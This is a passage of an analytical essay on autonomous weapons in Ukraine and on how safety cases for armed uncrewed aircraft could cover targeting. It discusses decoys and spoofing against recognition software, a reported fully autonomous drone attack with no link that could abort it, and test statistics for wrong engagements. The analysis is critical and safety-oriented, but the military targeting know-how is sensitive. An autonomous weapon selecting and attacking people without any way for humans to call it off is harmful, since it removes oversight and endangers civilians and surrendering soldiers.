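An armed system's camera faces deliberate deception as well as natural obstacles such as snow. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. They also attack navigation. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards "spoofing", which sends a receiver false coordinates, and towards overloading the receiver with corrupted data.

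Decoys mostly make an attacker waste ammunition. Bystanders are in danger when a decoy stands near people, or when forces disguise real targets as civilian objects and the attacker's developers widen the target category in response. If fighters start moving shells in delivery vans, developers may add delivery vans to the training set. Spoofing could move the whole attack to another place. A drone sent to search a square kilometre of trenches might search a village 3 kilometres away and correctly identify a truck there. These routes to a wrong engagement are plausible inferences, and investigators have not documented them.

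Decoys fool people too, and software may do better against some of them. CSIS reports that recognition software can expose decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also that decoys fool both algorithms and operators. These findings can both be true, since results may vary by decoy and over time. CSIS gives no counts for either, and its interviewees stressed that developers must keep retraining the software as the enemy changes tactics.

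An opponent can also learn from captured drones. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode, and Ukrainian specialists could read what the software had learned to look for. An air defence commander with that list could cover the propane tanks or put up decoys in an empty field. Ukrainian firms encrypt their own software partly to slow this kind of study. Even without reading the code, an opponent could test disguises on a captured drone until one worked.

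An enemy can adapt to an autonomous weapon's design, for example by using inflatable tanks as decoys. Hail and lightning do not adapt, so engineers can measure how strong lightning gets and design for it. Decoys also do the aircraft no harm, so there is no reason for NATO's airworthiness code to cover them.

### Orders with unstated exceptions

An officer who tells a platoon to attack enemy infantry in a wood doesn't need to add "unless they surrender" or "unless a family walks in". Soldiers have learned those exceptions, and the law requires them whether or not they are in the order. Software applies an exception only if developers have given it a way to recognise the situation, sensors that can detect it, and an instruction to stop.

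Current products classify objects by appearance, which is not enough to establish whether they are legitimate targets. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that fits most strike drones. CSIS reports that its software can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. A soldier with his hands up is still "infantry", and a minivan could belong to a mortar team or a civilian. With ZIR's module, an operator can judge whether a target is legitimate before locking on, but the company is working towards a system that finds and attacks targets independently.

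Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces used his drones in a fully autonomous attack in 2024. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which the software looked for targets on its own. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He says several Russian soldiers died. There was no link to the drones and no video from them. His company has not repeated the trial.

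Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies the claim with "if confirmed", and the man who described the test sells drones, so he has an interest in making them sound lethal. If his description is accurate, the main safeguard was the choice of area. Relying on that might be defensible for a trench line that no civilian has entered for a year, but it would not protect a soldier in the trench who was trying to surrender. With no link to the drones, nobody could have called them off.

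Inspection robots pose a milder form of the same problem. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about them with six British regulators. One group considered a robot that patrols railway lines and concluded that systems with human operators can often deal better with uncontrolled factors such as trespassers. This is expert opinion, and a small inspection robot is much less dangerous to a trespasser than an armed drone.

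A weapons clearance would not reveal a missing exception, because the release equipment would work correctly even if the target were surrendering.

### Decisions after the link is lost

Jamming is so heavy along the front in Ukraine that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Terminal guidance gets round this. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies to the area, confirms the target by eye and locks on. The software then completes the dive without further input, even if the radio link is lost. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

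AI guidance for drone strikes has become routine. Trench Art, which covers the technology of the war, dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike near Kharkiv in which the drone stayed locked on a Russian vehicle despite a "spotty" link. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

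The risk depends on how much time passes between a person's last look at the target and the weapon's arrival. The times in the table are rough and assume speeds of 100 km/h for small drones and 150 km/h for long-range ones.

| Arrangement | Last human look | Flight after that |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance, using ZIR's module | An operator sees the target on a screen | Up to 3 km, or just under 2 minutes |
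| Kokhanovskyy's claimed test | People choose an area before launch | About 10 minutes, then a search |
| Zaporizhzhia | People choose a petrol station before launch | At least 14 km, or more than 8 minutes |
| Long-range strike on a fixed site | Analysts study the site before launch | Over 1,250 km, or more than 8 hours |

Two minutes matters little for a tank in a field, but a bus could stop next to the tank in that time. A visual tracker can also change targets by mistake. In each new frame, it finds the patch that best matches the target in earlier frames, so when two similar trucks pass each other, it can start following the wrong one. A pilot with a working link might notice the switch.

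An oil refinery will still be there after eight hours, but the people in and around it may have changed. CSIS found in 2025 that operators of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, still steered most of the final approach by hand. By June 2026, the defence ministry was describing drones that compare the ground with stored satellite images and then switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). The stored images can also be out of date, so a drone that relies on them may be trying to match a road layout that shelling has altered.

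Jamming by the attacker's own side can break the link between the operator and the weapon. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. An operator who sees children near the target may therefore be unable to abort the attack because a jammer protecting a neighbouring unit has blocked the signal.

Airworthiness authorities examine link loss, usually by asking whether the aircraft will fly home or come down somewhere harmless. But the safe state that Australia's manual suggests for weapons without a link would defeat much of the purpose of terminal guidance, which armies buy so that an attack continues without one. Manufacturers can therefore advertise behaviour that an airworthiness assessment would treat as a hazard.

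### The same error in every drone

Drones with identical software make the same mistakes. If one would attack a certain model of ambulance in a certain light, so would all the others, and a force may launch hundreds before anyone works out why they are attacking ambulances. Pilots' mistakes are not fully independent either, since they share training and habits, but one crew may confuse an ambulance with an army truck while the next crew doesn't, and the first crew can learn from the mistake.

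Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having a second observer confirm the target. Suppose each of two observers mistakes a bus for a troop carrier once in 100 sightings. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same bus once in 10,000 sightings. If the second observer is another drone with the same software and much the same view, both may be wrong nearly once in 100.

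The conditions for such an error already exist in Ukraine. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, makes a drone guidance module. When CSIS studied it, the module cost about $50 to $100, and dozens of drone manufacturers had built it into their products. Many developers also start from the same open-source vision models, so competing products may share weaknesses that none of the firms introduced. The mechanism is sound, but the risk is still conjecture because no drone fleet is publicly known to have attacked a series of wrong targets due to one software error.

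A common module also has an advantage, because once developers understand an error, they can correct it in every drone. Retraining every pilot takes months, and the results vary.

An authority that clears one drone type at a time may approve 20 airframes from 20 companies without anyone listing which of them use the same recognition model. One airframe can also carry several sets of decision software. The American YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed fighters, has switched between programs from two companies in mid-flight.

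### Drones that react to other drones

Several autonomous drones can make a mistake together that none of them would make alone. Suppose drone A, with a poor view, labels a tractor "rocket launcher" with 60 per cent confidence and broadcasts the report. Drone B's own estimate is also uncertain, but it treats A's report as independent evidence and raises its estimate to 80 per cent. When B broadcasts that figure, A counts it as confirmation. The pair's confidence may now be high enough to trigger an attack, although neither drone has made a new observation of the tractor. Engineers who combine data from several sensors know this problem and can guard against it by recording the source of each piece of evidence. But the safeguard has to work across all the drones, and testing a single drone can't show whether it does.

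Swarms rely heavily on this kind of exchange. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, notes that swarms largely depend on AI to work together, find targets and divide up tasks. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine in early 2025. A year later, Kostiuk and colleagues concluded that limits in communication and reliability made small teams of people and machines more practical than swarms. The six drones at Zaporizhzhia don't seem to have been a swarm in this sense, since none of them was transmitting.

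Drones that never communicate can still affect each other. The first explosion fills the scene with smoke, flames and running people, and the drones that follow have to recognise their targets in conditions their training may not have covered. The launches at Zaporizhzhia came in waves, so this could happen with drones already in use, though there is no public evidence that it has caused one to attack the wrong target.

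Interactions with an enemy's systems are harder to foresee because neither side can test against the other's software. The plans of one company, The Fourth Law, include sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and launch by themselves when they detected an incoming enemy drone. If both armies had such sentries, a bird or a returning friendly drone might trigger a launch on one side, and the launched drones might then trigger the sentries opposite. Whether the exchange stopped or spread would depend on detection ranges and firing rules that each army keeps secret. It could begin without a fault on either side, and people in the trenches might have only seconds to stop it. This scenario is speculative, and the sentries were still in development when the company described them.

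A platform clearance may establish that drones won't collide, but the tractor example involves no risk of collision.

### Might software make fewer mistakes than people?

Human performance is not a very demanding standard. The F-15 pilots over Iraq looked at the Black Hawks for a few seconds and misidentified them. The Technology and Society essay cites research showing that people in combat overlook relevant information under time pressure, and adds that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Drone pilots in Ukraine also contend with video delays of two to three seconds, tiredness and the fear of an enemy strike on their position. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can examine every frame from the camera.

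CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot said there was "absolutely no way" he could have hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away without it. Hitting more often also improves safety. If a unit needs one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine, fewer warheads miss, and misses can kill people, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia show.

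Kramer also reports the argument that future weapons ought to have AI because an artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit. This is persuasive if a drone with AI replaces an unguided shell fired at the same place, but weaker if the drone makes commanders willing to attack places they would never have shelled.

But the Ukrainian success rates measure how often drones reached targets that people had usually already picked, and people can pick the wrong one. In 1999, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, so more accurate guidance would not have prevented the mistake.

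The Technology and Society essay argues that guided weapons already outperform pilots against mapped, stationary targets such as bridges. For targets that move or appear unexpectedly, it proposes a fair standard: a weapon should have to be proven significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at responding to events within the rules of engagement.

An experiment could test this for the drone that hunts ammunition trucks. The organisers would film several hundred approaches in the region and season of the planned operation. Some would show loaded trucks, and others empty trucks, farm vehicles, decoys, people surrendering, and families arriving halfway through. Neither the software nor the crews would have seen the films before. Experienced crews would work through them at the end of a long shift, with realistic delays and jamming, and the software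 would get the same pictures and the same time to decide. A third group of crews would use the software as an adviser, since that is often the real alternative.

The organisers would have to score attacks on the wrong targets separately from failures to attack the right ones, because software that never fires makes no wrong attacks. The most useful comparison is how many wrong attacks each group makes when all groups stop the same share of loaded trucks. A separate team should also try to fool both the crews and the software, and have time to learn from each attempt.

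Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an armed system that selects its own targets. The September trial in Ukraine did not measure wrong attacks, and the success rates in the CSIS study come from interviews, not from matched groups facing the same targets. Armed forces may have better results but keep them secret, with good reason, because publishing them could show an enemy which disguises work. Even if the software clearly did better, the result would apply mainly to the kind of target and the conditions in the films. The same program might be better than tired crews at finding tanks on open ground but worse at finding pickups in a market town.

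## How should the safety case be scoped to include use?

A safety case that relied on comparing software with crews would have to state the test conditions in its main claim and show that the armed force will stay within them.

Even a fairly favourable example shows how hard this is. Suppose an air force has an uncrewed aircraft with a military type certificate and a weapons clearance for the small missile it carries. The air force wants it to search a defined area for enemy air-defence radars and attack any it finds without asking a human for approval. These radars are easier targets for software than pickup trucks, because their signals differ from model to model and civilians don't use them.

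### Writing the top claim

"The aircraft is safe" would be a poor main claim because nobody could say what would refute it. A better one, with invented details, is:

> Between midnight and 4 a.m. on any night in the next two weeks, inside the 30-by-40-kilometre area marked on the chart, the aircraft will attack only transmitting radars of two named military types. No more than one attack in 500 will be a wrong engagement, whether the victims are civilians, medical staff, friendly or neutral forces, or enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

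The area determines which other transmitters the software will encounter, such as the approach radar at a civil airport. The two radar types give engineers something to test. The two-week limit matters because the enemy can change its signals and people can move into the area. The list of victims is there because NATO's airworthiness code mainly covers people the aircraft might crash into. The one-in-500 figure is a placeholder, since setting and testing a tolerable rate is a separate problem.

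Some attacks are hard to classify. The missile might hit the right radar while a family is sheltering beside it. This attack could be lawful or unlawful, because the law permits some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An aircraft that detects only radio signals can't tell that the family is there. The air force could have the commander choose an area where likely radar sites are far from homes, but the safety case then has to include evidence that the commander did so.

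### Dividing the claim

The table divides the main claim into six parts. The last column lists each part's assumptions and which other part has to support them.

| Part | Claim | Main evidence | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The aircraft stays under control and goes where its computers send it | Type certificate | Mission software cannot disturb the flight controls (targeting function); nobody sends the aircraft into weather it can't handle (operating limits) |
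| Carriage and release | A missile leaves only on command, and leaves cleanly | Weapons clearance | There is a good reason for the command (targeting function) |
| Targeting function | The software selects only the two radar types and holds fire when unsure, and the missile hits what the software selected | Recognition trials and missile firings | No protected radar in the area has a similar signal (command); the aircraft knows where it is (platform); someone will notice if the enemy changes its signals (monitoring) |
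| Command | Every radar of those types in the area is a lawful target, and the commander knows what the software cannot do | Intelligence, legal advice and training records | The error rates from the trials also hold in this area (targeting function) |
| Operating limits | The aircraft does not search or fire outside the stated area, hours and weather | Flight tests and checks of the boundary data | The aircraft's position is accurate despite jamming (platform); staff entered the right boundary (command) |
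| Monitoring | Someone or something notices when conditions no longer match the claim, stops further attacks and records what each missile hit | Tests of the link, exercises and strike recordings | The link works (platform); an officer is watching and has the authority to stop (command) |

The type certificate directly supports only the platform claim, and perhaps not all of it. An aircraft that plans its own search route near enemy air defences may fly unpredictably and face jamming. NATO's code covers neither, so the certifying authority would have to add conditions for them.

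A certificate can be only one part of the safety argument even when the aircraft is unarmed. In *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, Denney and Pai drafted a preliminary safety case at NASA's Ames Research Center for an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 450 kilograms, for jobs such as precision agriculture. They treated the requirements for the type certificate as one component of overall safety. One hazard was losing control near the edge of the permitted area and crashing where people live. Barriers against this included a sound design, an electronic boundary, automatic flight termination and the ability to descend without engine power. They rated the risk of such a crash as high without these barriers and medium with them.

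Denney and Pai also warn against assuming that barriers are independent, since one cause can defeat several. For example, if the radar-hunting aircraft received a false satellite position, it could search the wrong valley while its boundary check and the operator's map both showed it inside the permitted area.

The weapons clearance stops applying at the safe separation distance, so another part of the safety case has to cover the rest of the missile's flight. In the table, this falls under the targeting function because a missile's own seeker may determine what it hits, as in the Patriot attack on the F/A-18. Designers of missiles that home in on radar signals must also decide in advance whether the missile should continue to the radar's last known position, look for another signal or destroy itself if the crew switches the radar off.

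Everything in the last column should be a conclusion somewhere else in the safety case. Suppose that, after a flood warning, a civil agency drives a mobile weather radar into the area. The engineers never tested the software on that model because they relied on the commander's staff to keep the aircraft away from civil radars. The staff checked for airports but not for weather radars, because the trial report listed a low error rate, which they took to mean the software could recognise any civil radar. Each group relied on the other, and neither has evidence about weather radars. A reviewer can find such gaps by tracing each assumption until it reaches evidence or comes back to where it started.

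### Finding the dangerous decisions

The most detailed public method for an argument like this comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) updates a method first issued in 2022. It divides the main claim into one part about the system inside its defined operating context and another about what happens when the system strays outside it. To satisfy the second part, the radar-hunting aircraft might have to fly home without firing.

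To define the operating context, engineers list what the system can do by itself, what is in its surroundings and which situations it may meet. For an office robot, listing "doors" is too vague, because some laser sensors cannot detect a see-through door. Listing "radars" would be too vague for this aircraft, because the area may contain airport radars, weather radars, navigation radars on boats and enemy decoys. However, too much detail soon makes the number of combinations too large to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to include things that have no part in the task, which here means nearly every civilian transmitter.

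The engineers then break each situation into steps and look for the points where the system makes a decision. For each decision, they compare the actual situation with the system's assessment of it, and work out what would follow from each option. The table shows this analysis for a few of the radar-hunting aircraft's decisions.

| What is there | What the software believes | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
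| Enemy radar | Enemy radar | Attack | The intended result, if nobody protected is nearby |
| Enemy radar | Weather radar | Hold fire | The radar may help to shoot down friendly aircraft |
| Weather radar | Enemy radar | Attack | Wrong engagement |
| Weather radar | Weather radar | Attack | Wrong engagement despite correct identification |
| Enemy radar whose crew is surrendering | Enemy radar | Attack | Wrong engagement despite correct identification |

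Under the York method, a hazardous scenario consists of a situation and a decision. The system's belief isn't part of it, because a false belief is just one of the possible causes. If a weather radar is transmitting while the aircraft searches the area, and the aircraft fires at the radar, the scenario is hazardous whatever the system's belief.

This is useful because a project that counted only misidentifications would miss the last two rows. Software could identify a weather radar correctly and still attack it if, for example, a programmer had set it to attack every transmitter within 200 metres of a confirmed target. A crew that surrenders will probably switch its radar off, but if it doesn't, the aircraft has no sensor that could reveal the surrender, and more training on radar signals would not help. The air force would have to add a sensor, assign a person to watch for surrender, or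 admit that the aircraft cannot meet that part of the claim.

The next step is the safe operating concept, which defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements for the system's visible behaviour. One requirement might be, "If the aircraft detects a signal that it cannot assign to either named radar type, it shall not attack the source." Engineers work out later which sensor or program has to meet each requirement, and they could use a run-time monitor to enforce some of them.

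The concept can also include tighter limits for when something goes wrong. In one of York's examples, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed. If the radar-hunting aircraft loses satellite navigation, it could keep attacking but stay well inside the boundary, or it could search the whole area but only report what it finds. The second option is safer for people on the ground because a position error could then cause a false report but not an attack.

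### How scope affects testing

York's method for whole systems leaves the development of individual components to other guidance. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the British professional network the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), gives more detail on the software and contains 44 objectives at three levels. The computation level covers the program that turns an input into an output, including the data used to train it. The architecture level covers how the rest of the system handles errors by that program. The platform level covers what the finished system should and should not do.

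The club's term "platform" can be confusing because it means everything that delivers the capability to the user. For an armed aircraft, that would include the choice of target as well as the vehicle. A contractor who reports meeting the platform-level objectives is therefore claiming much more than a type certificate supports. The table applies some of the objectives to the radar-hunting aircraft.

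| Level | Objective, in brief | Question for the radar-hunting aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The data capture the required behaviour | Do the training recordings include weather and airport radars, labelled as things to leave alone? |
| Computation | The project guards against changes in the inputs | What will the software do when the enemy reprograms its radars? |
| Architecture | The system tolerates incorrect outputs | What could still stop the missile after a confident wrong label? |
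| Platform | The project defines acceptably safe behaviour | Which attacks count as wrong, and how many are tolerable? |
| Platform | The system is protected from adversaries | What if the enemy imitates one of its own radars from the roof of a hospital? |

The Safety Critical Systems Club also points out that an autonomous system's accident may not be obvious if the system damaged something else and was itself unharmed. This is particularly relevant to weapons, because the aircraft will fly home undamaged after most wrong engagements. Somebody therefore has to examine what each missile hit, and the air force has to keep enough data to reconstruct why the software selected it.

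The club recommends putting more effort into the parts of a system whose failure would do more harm. In its illustrative scheme for software, every project tests whether a program meets its requirements. For the most critical programs, an independent party does the testing, and the project also checks that the training data include rare but important events and protects the program against inputs designed to fool it. The club has less confidence in this scheme than in the objectives, but many safety standards work on the same principle.

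The scope of the safety case affects how much testing the software gets. If the case covers only flight and weapon release, engineers could reasonably give the recognition program the lowest grade, because a wrong label doesn't stop the aircraft from flying or the missile from leaving cleanly. If the case also covers use, it has to consider that the same wrong label can kill people, so the program belongs in the highest grade.

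### Recording reasons for doubt

The consultancy Adelard wrote safety case templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. In them, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define an acceptably safe system as one that meets its safety requirements well enough for the duty holder to sign it off. The argument then has to show that the requirements are the right ones, and that the system meets them when it enters service and will continue to do so.

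Their most useful idea for weapons is the "defeater", a reason why a claim might not hold. If the claim is that the software selects only the two named radar types, a trial recording of it selecting a fishing boat's radar would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. An example would be that the engineers recorded all their test signals from the same hilltop in dry weather.

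The team has to answer each defeater, perhaps with new trials, a narrower claim or an argument that the defeater doesn't apply. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim. A counter-case would suit targeting software well, because an enemy will look for the same weaknesses.

In the templates, Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that engineers may be able to trace a requirement for a neural network only to the whole network or to a large body of training data, and may never be able to guarantee that the software always meets it. They therefore recommend setting an acceptable threshold as clearly as possible and justifying any shortfall, and they note that this takes expertise in both machine learning and risk.

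### What these methods leave out for weapons

None of these methods shows how to decide which attacks are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues require a definition of "sufficiently safe" before their process can produce a result, and they leave the legal and ethical questions behind that definition to other guidance. They also do not cover systems that work together, such as a group of radar-hunting aircraft, or safety work after a system enters service.

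Defining "safe enough" is hard even for cars. The Law Commission asked the British public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. None of these options won a majority. Hawkins and colleagues say the definition should account for how much risk the people affected will tolerate. In a war, many of those people live in the area where the aircraft will search, and the air force is unlikely to consult them. An official would have to speak for them, but no one clearly has that job under the existing approvals.

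The Safety Critical Systems Club also excludes ethics and legal frameworks, and it does not yet consider its objectives "proven through use". It admits that the best way to meet them is often unclear.

Adelard's templates have the most revealing restriction because a defence laboratory paid for them. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that their two intended uses, a transport vehicle and a surveillance drone, had "passive defences only", such as armour. They say this leaves little tension between safety and operational needs, and they don't address the ethics and legality of autonomous fighting systems. In an uncertain situation, a transport vehicle can often just stop, whereas if the radar-hunting aircraft holds fire, the radar may help to shoot down a friendly crew an hour later.

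*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) reports that the latest version of Defence Standard 00-056, the British standard for defence equipment, does not address AI. The paper proposes a way to produce the missing evidence about AI for a ship's safety case, but its example is collision avoidance rather than the use of weapons.

Collisions are nearly always bad, so an engineer can count each one as a failure. But a missile that destroys an enemy radar and kills its operators may have done what it should. To use any of these methods, a safety analyst has to separate lawful, intended harm from wrong engagements, and needs lawyers and commanders to say which is which.

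### Does the use of force belong in a safety case?

One view is that the safety case should grow to cover the whole attack. A missile that kills people near a weather radar does the same harm whether it was aimed at them or fell off the aircraft. Safety engineers already know how to look for hazards, test software according to the harm it can do, and present a risk to someone who must accept or refuse it. Treating target identification as a safety matter also has some legal support. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to strike out negligence claims over a British tank that had fired on another in Iraq. The claimants argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training. But the victims were British soldiers, so the case doesn't show that a similar duty is owed to civilians in enemy territory.

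The opposing view is that lawful force is not a safety matter, and that decisions about its use should stay with lawyers and commanders, who, unlike engineers, are trained to decide whether an attack is justified. Commanders and engineers also apply different tests, so a commander may lawfully accept a risk to civilians that a British duty holder would have to reduce further under the ALARP test. A safety case that covered every attack would also have to change whenever the intelligence changed, which could be several times a night.

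This second view is persuasive for a deliberate attack on an enemy radar. Whether the radar is worth attacking, and how much harm to its surroundings is acceptable, are not engineering questions. The view is much weaker when the software attacks a weather radar by mistake, because nobody made a decision that a lawyer could defend. How often the software makes that mistake in given conditions is a fact about the equipment, which lawyers and commanders need to know but cannot find out for themselves. If the safety case excludes use, the engineers may have no obligation to tell them.

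A third arrangement keeps separate cases but connects them through a stated interface. Denney and Pai use a suitable notation, which divides an argument into modules that can make some of their claims available to each other. A "contract" records how a claim in one module supports the argument in another. The notation also has symbols for claims that still lack support, so the diagram shows where evidence is missing.

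For the radar-hunting aircraft, the engineers' side of the contract could state:

- the two radar types, and the version of the signal library that the software uses
- the rate of wrong selections in trials, and the weather and terrain of those trials
- which civil transmitters the engineers tested, and which they did not
- the date or event after which the results no longer apply

The commander's staff would state which transmitters they know of in the area, when they last checked, how far the likely radar sites are from homes, and which officer can stop the attacks. If the staff list a weather radar and the engineers have not tested any, anyone who compares the two statements can see the problem before launch. The commander can also move the search area without reassessing the evidence about the wings.

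An interface can look complete in the documents and still fail. For example, the daily flight schedule over northern Iraq listed the Black Hawks but not when they would be flying. Separate safety cases can also leave nobody responsible for the whole system, even if everyone is responsible for part of it.

The third arrangement is still the best, as long as one named person owns the main claim and can refuse to let the aircraft launch. That person would have to confirm that the engineers' evidence covers the area the commander has chosen, but would not need to recheck the airframe or the lawyers' conclusions. In Britain, the job could go to the two-star officer who already owns the aircraft's safety case or to the operational commander. There are arguments for both, but the choice has to be made in advance.

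### The Nimrod safety case

A larger safety case could also just mean more paperwork. Britain has a well-known example. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably come into contact with a hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence's project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

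Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people working on it had wasted that chance. They generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented the task as finished when about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified.

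The same assumption would be easy to make about the radar-hunting aircraft, because it has a type certificate, its missile has a clearance, and lawyers have reviewed the weapon. An engineer assessing the hazard "aircraft attacks a civil radar" might write "the commander will select a suitable area" and mark it closed. That assigns the problem to the commander without any evidence that the commander can solve it. Targeting software is also harder to check than the Nimrod was. An inspector could have seen how close the Nimrod's duct was to the fuel system, but nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network that it will confuse two radars.

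Still, the Nimrod is a poor argument for leaving use out of the safety case. If use is left out, the assumption that the aircraft is safe anyway remains, and reviewers have no written claim to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, more readable and more focused on the main risks. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

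Some of the methods above could help. Before the trials, the air force could write down the main claim and the results that would make it refuse to launch. It could put the number of unanswered defeaters on the first page of the safety case. It could also commission a counter-case, though formal independence isn't enough, since Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly as independent adviser. The counter-case team would need time, access to the software and an incentive to find faults. The air force could start by lending the team a weather radar and giving it a month to make the aircraft select the radar as a target.

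## Can the rate of wrong engagements be measured?

The hypothetical safety case for the radar-hunting aircraft allows no more than one wrong engagement in 500 attacks. With well over a thousand trials, testers can check whether the aircraft meets this limit in conditions they can reproduce, but they can't check it for a war because the enemy partly controls the conditions the aircraft will meet. The practical question is how well the error rate on a test range predicts the rate in combat.

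### Flight hours, attacks and objects

Airworthiness engineers usually state failure rates per flight hour, since an engine can fail whether or not the aircraft attacks anything. A wrong engagement can happen only during an attack, so it makes more sense to count wrong engagements per attack. Recognition software has a separate error rate, counted per object it examines. A contractor's promise of "one error in a thousand" can't be tested unless the contractor specifies whether that means per flight hour, per attack or per object.

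To compare these risks, an official has to convert them to the same unit. The figures here are illustrative:

- The aircraft has a catastrophic failure once in a million flight hours and flies 20-hour sorties. The risk per sortie is 20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.
- It attacks once every ten sorties, and 1 per cent of its attacks hit a wrong target. The risk per sortie is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

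Wrong engagements are then fifty times as frequent as catastrophic failures, so an official who saw only the platform's figure would see about 2 per cent of the combined total. The ratio depends heavily on how often the aircraft attacks. At one attack in 1,000 sorties, wrong engagements would be half as frequent as catastrophic failures. Both figures count events, not deaths.

Directly testing for a crash rate of one in a million per hour would take roughly three million flight hours without a crash, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, as in the earlier fault tree for the two release signals. They can't divide a neural network's classification of a truck into parts with known, independent failure rates, so they have to test the whole function. Adding a different kind of sensor helps if the two sensors make mistakes about different objects, but engineers also need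 trials to show that they do.

### When targets are rare

Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are ammunition trucks. Its software nominates 95 per cent of the ammunition trucks as targets, but it also wrongly nominates 1 per cent of the other vehicles. On average, it nominates 9.5 ammunition trucks and 9.9 other vehicles (1 per cent of 990), so slightly more than half of its nominations are wrong.

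The same software does much better where targets are common:

| Ammunition trucks among 1,000 vehicles | Correct nominations | False nominations | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |

A test with equal numbers of targets and other vehicles, a natural design, would therefore greatly understate the rate of wrong engagements. The testers need to report the detection and false-alarm rates separately so the commander's staff can combine them with an estimate of how many real targets are in the area.

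Accuracy is an even worse guide. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs American operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines it as the percentage of correct predictions. In the area with ten ammunition trucks, the software is 98.96 per cent accurate, but a program that never nominated anything would score higher, at 99 per cent. The manual also requires test strategies to include precision, which is the share of nominations that are correct (49 per cent here), and recall, which is the share of real targets found (95 per cent).

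If every nomination led to an attack, meeting the one-in-500 limit in this area would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 52,000 vehicles. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the software more cautious, but it will then miss more targets. If it found only seven of the ten trucks and gave one false alarm per 10,000 vehicles, about 1.4 per cent of its nominations would be wrong, down from 51 per cent but still seven times the limit.

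The false-alarm rate also has to be per vehicle, not per look, because a circling drone may examine the same tractor ten times. If each look has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten looks is nearly 10 per cent when the errors are independent. It stays at 1 per cent when the software misidentifies the same 1 per cent of tractors at every look.

### How many trials are enough?

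If the software attacks wrongly in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Claim: error rate below | Error-free trials needed |
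|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% (one in 500) | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

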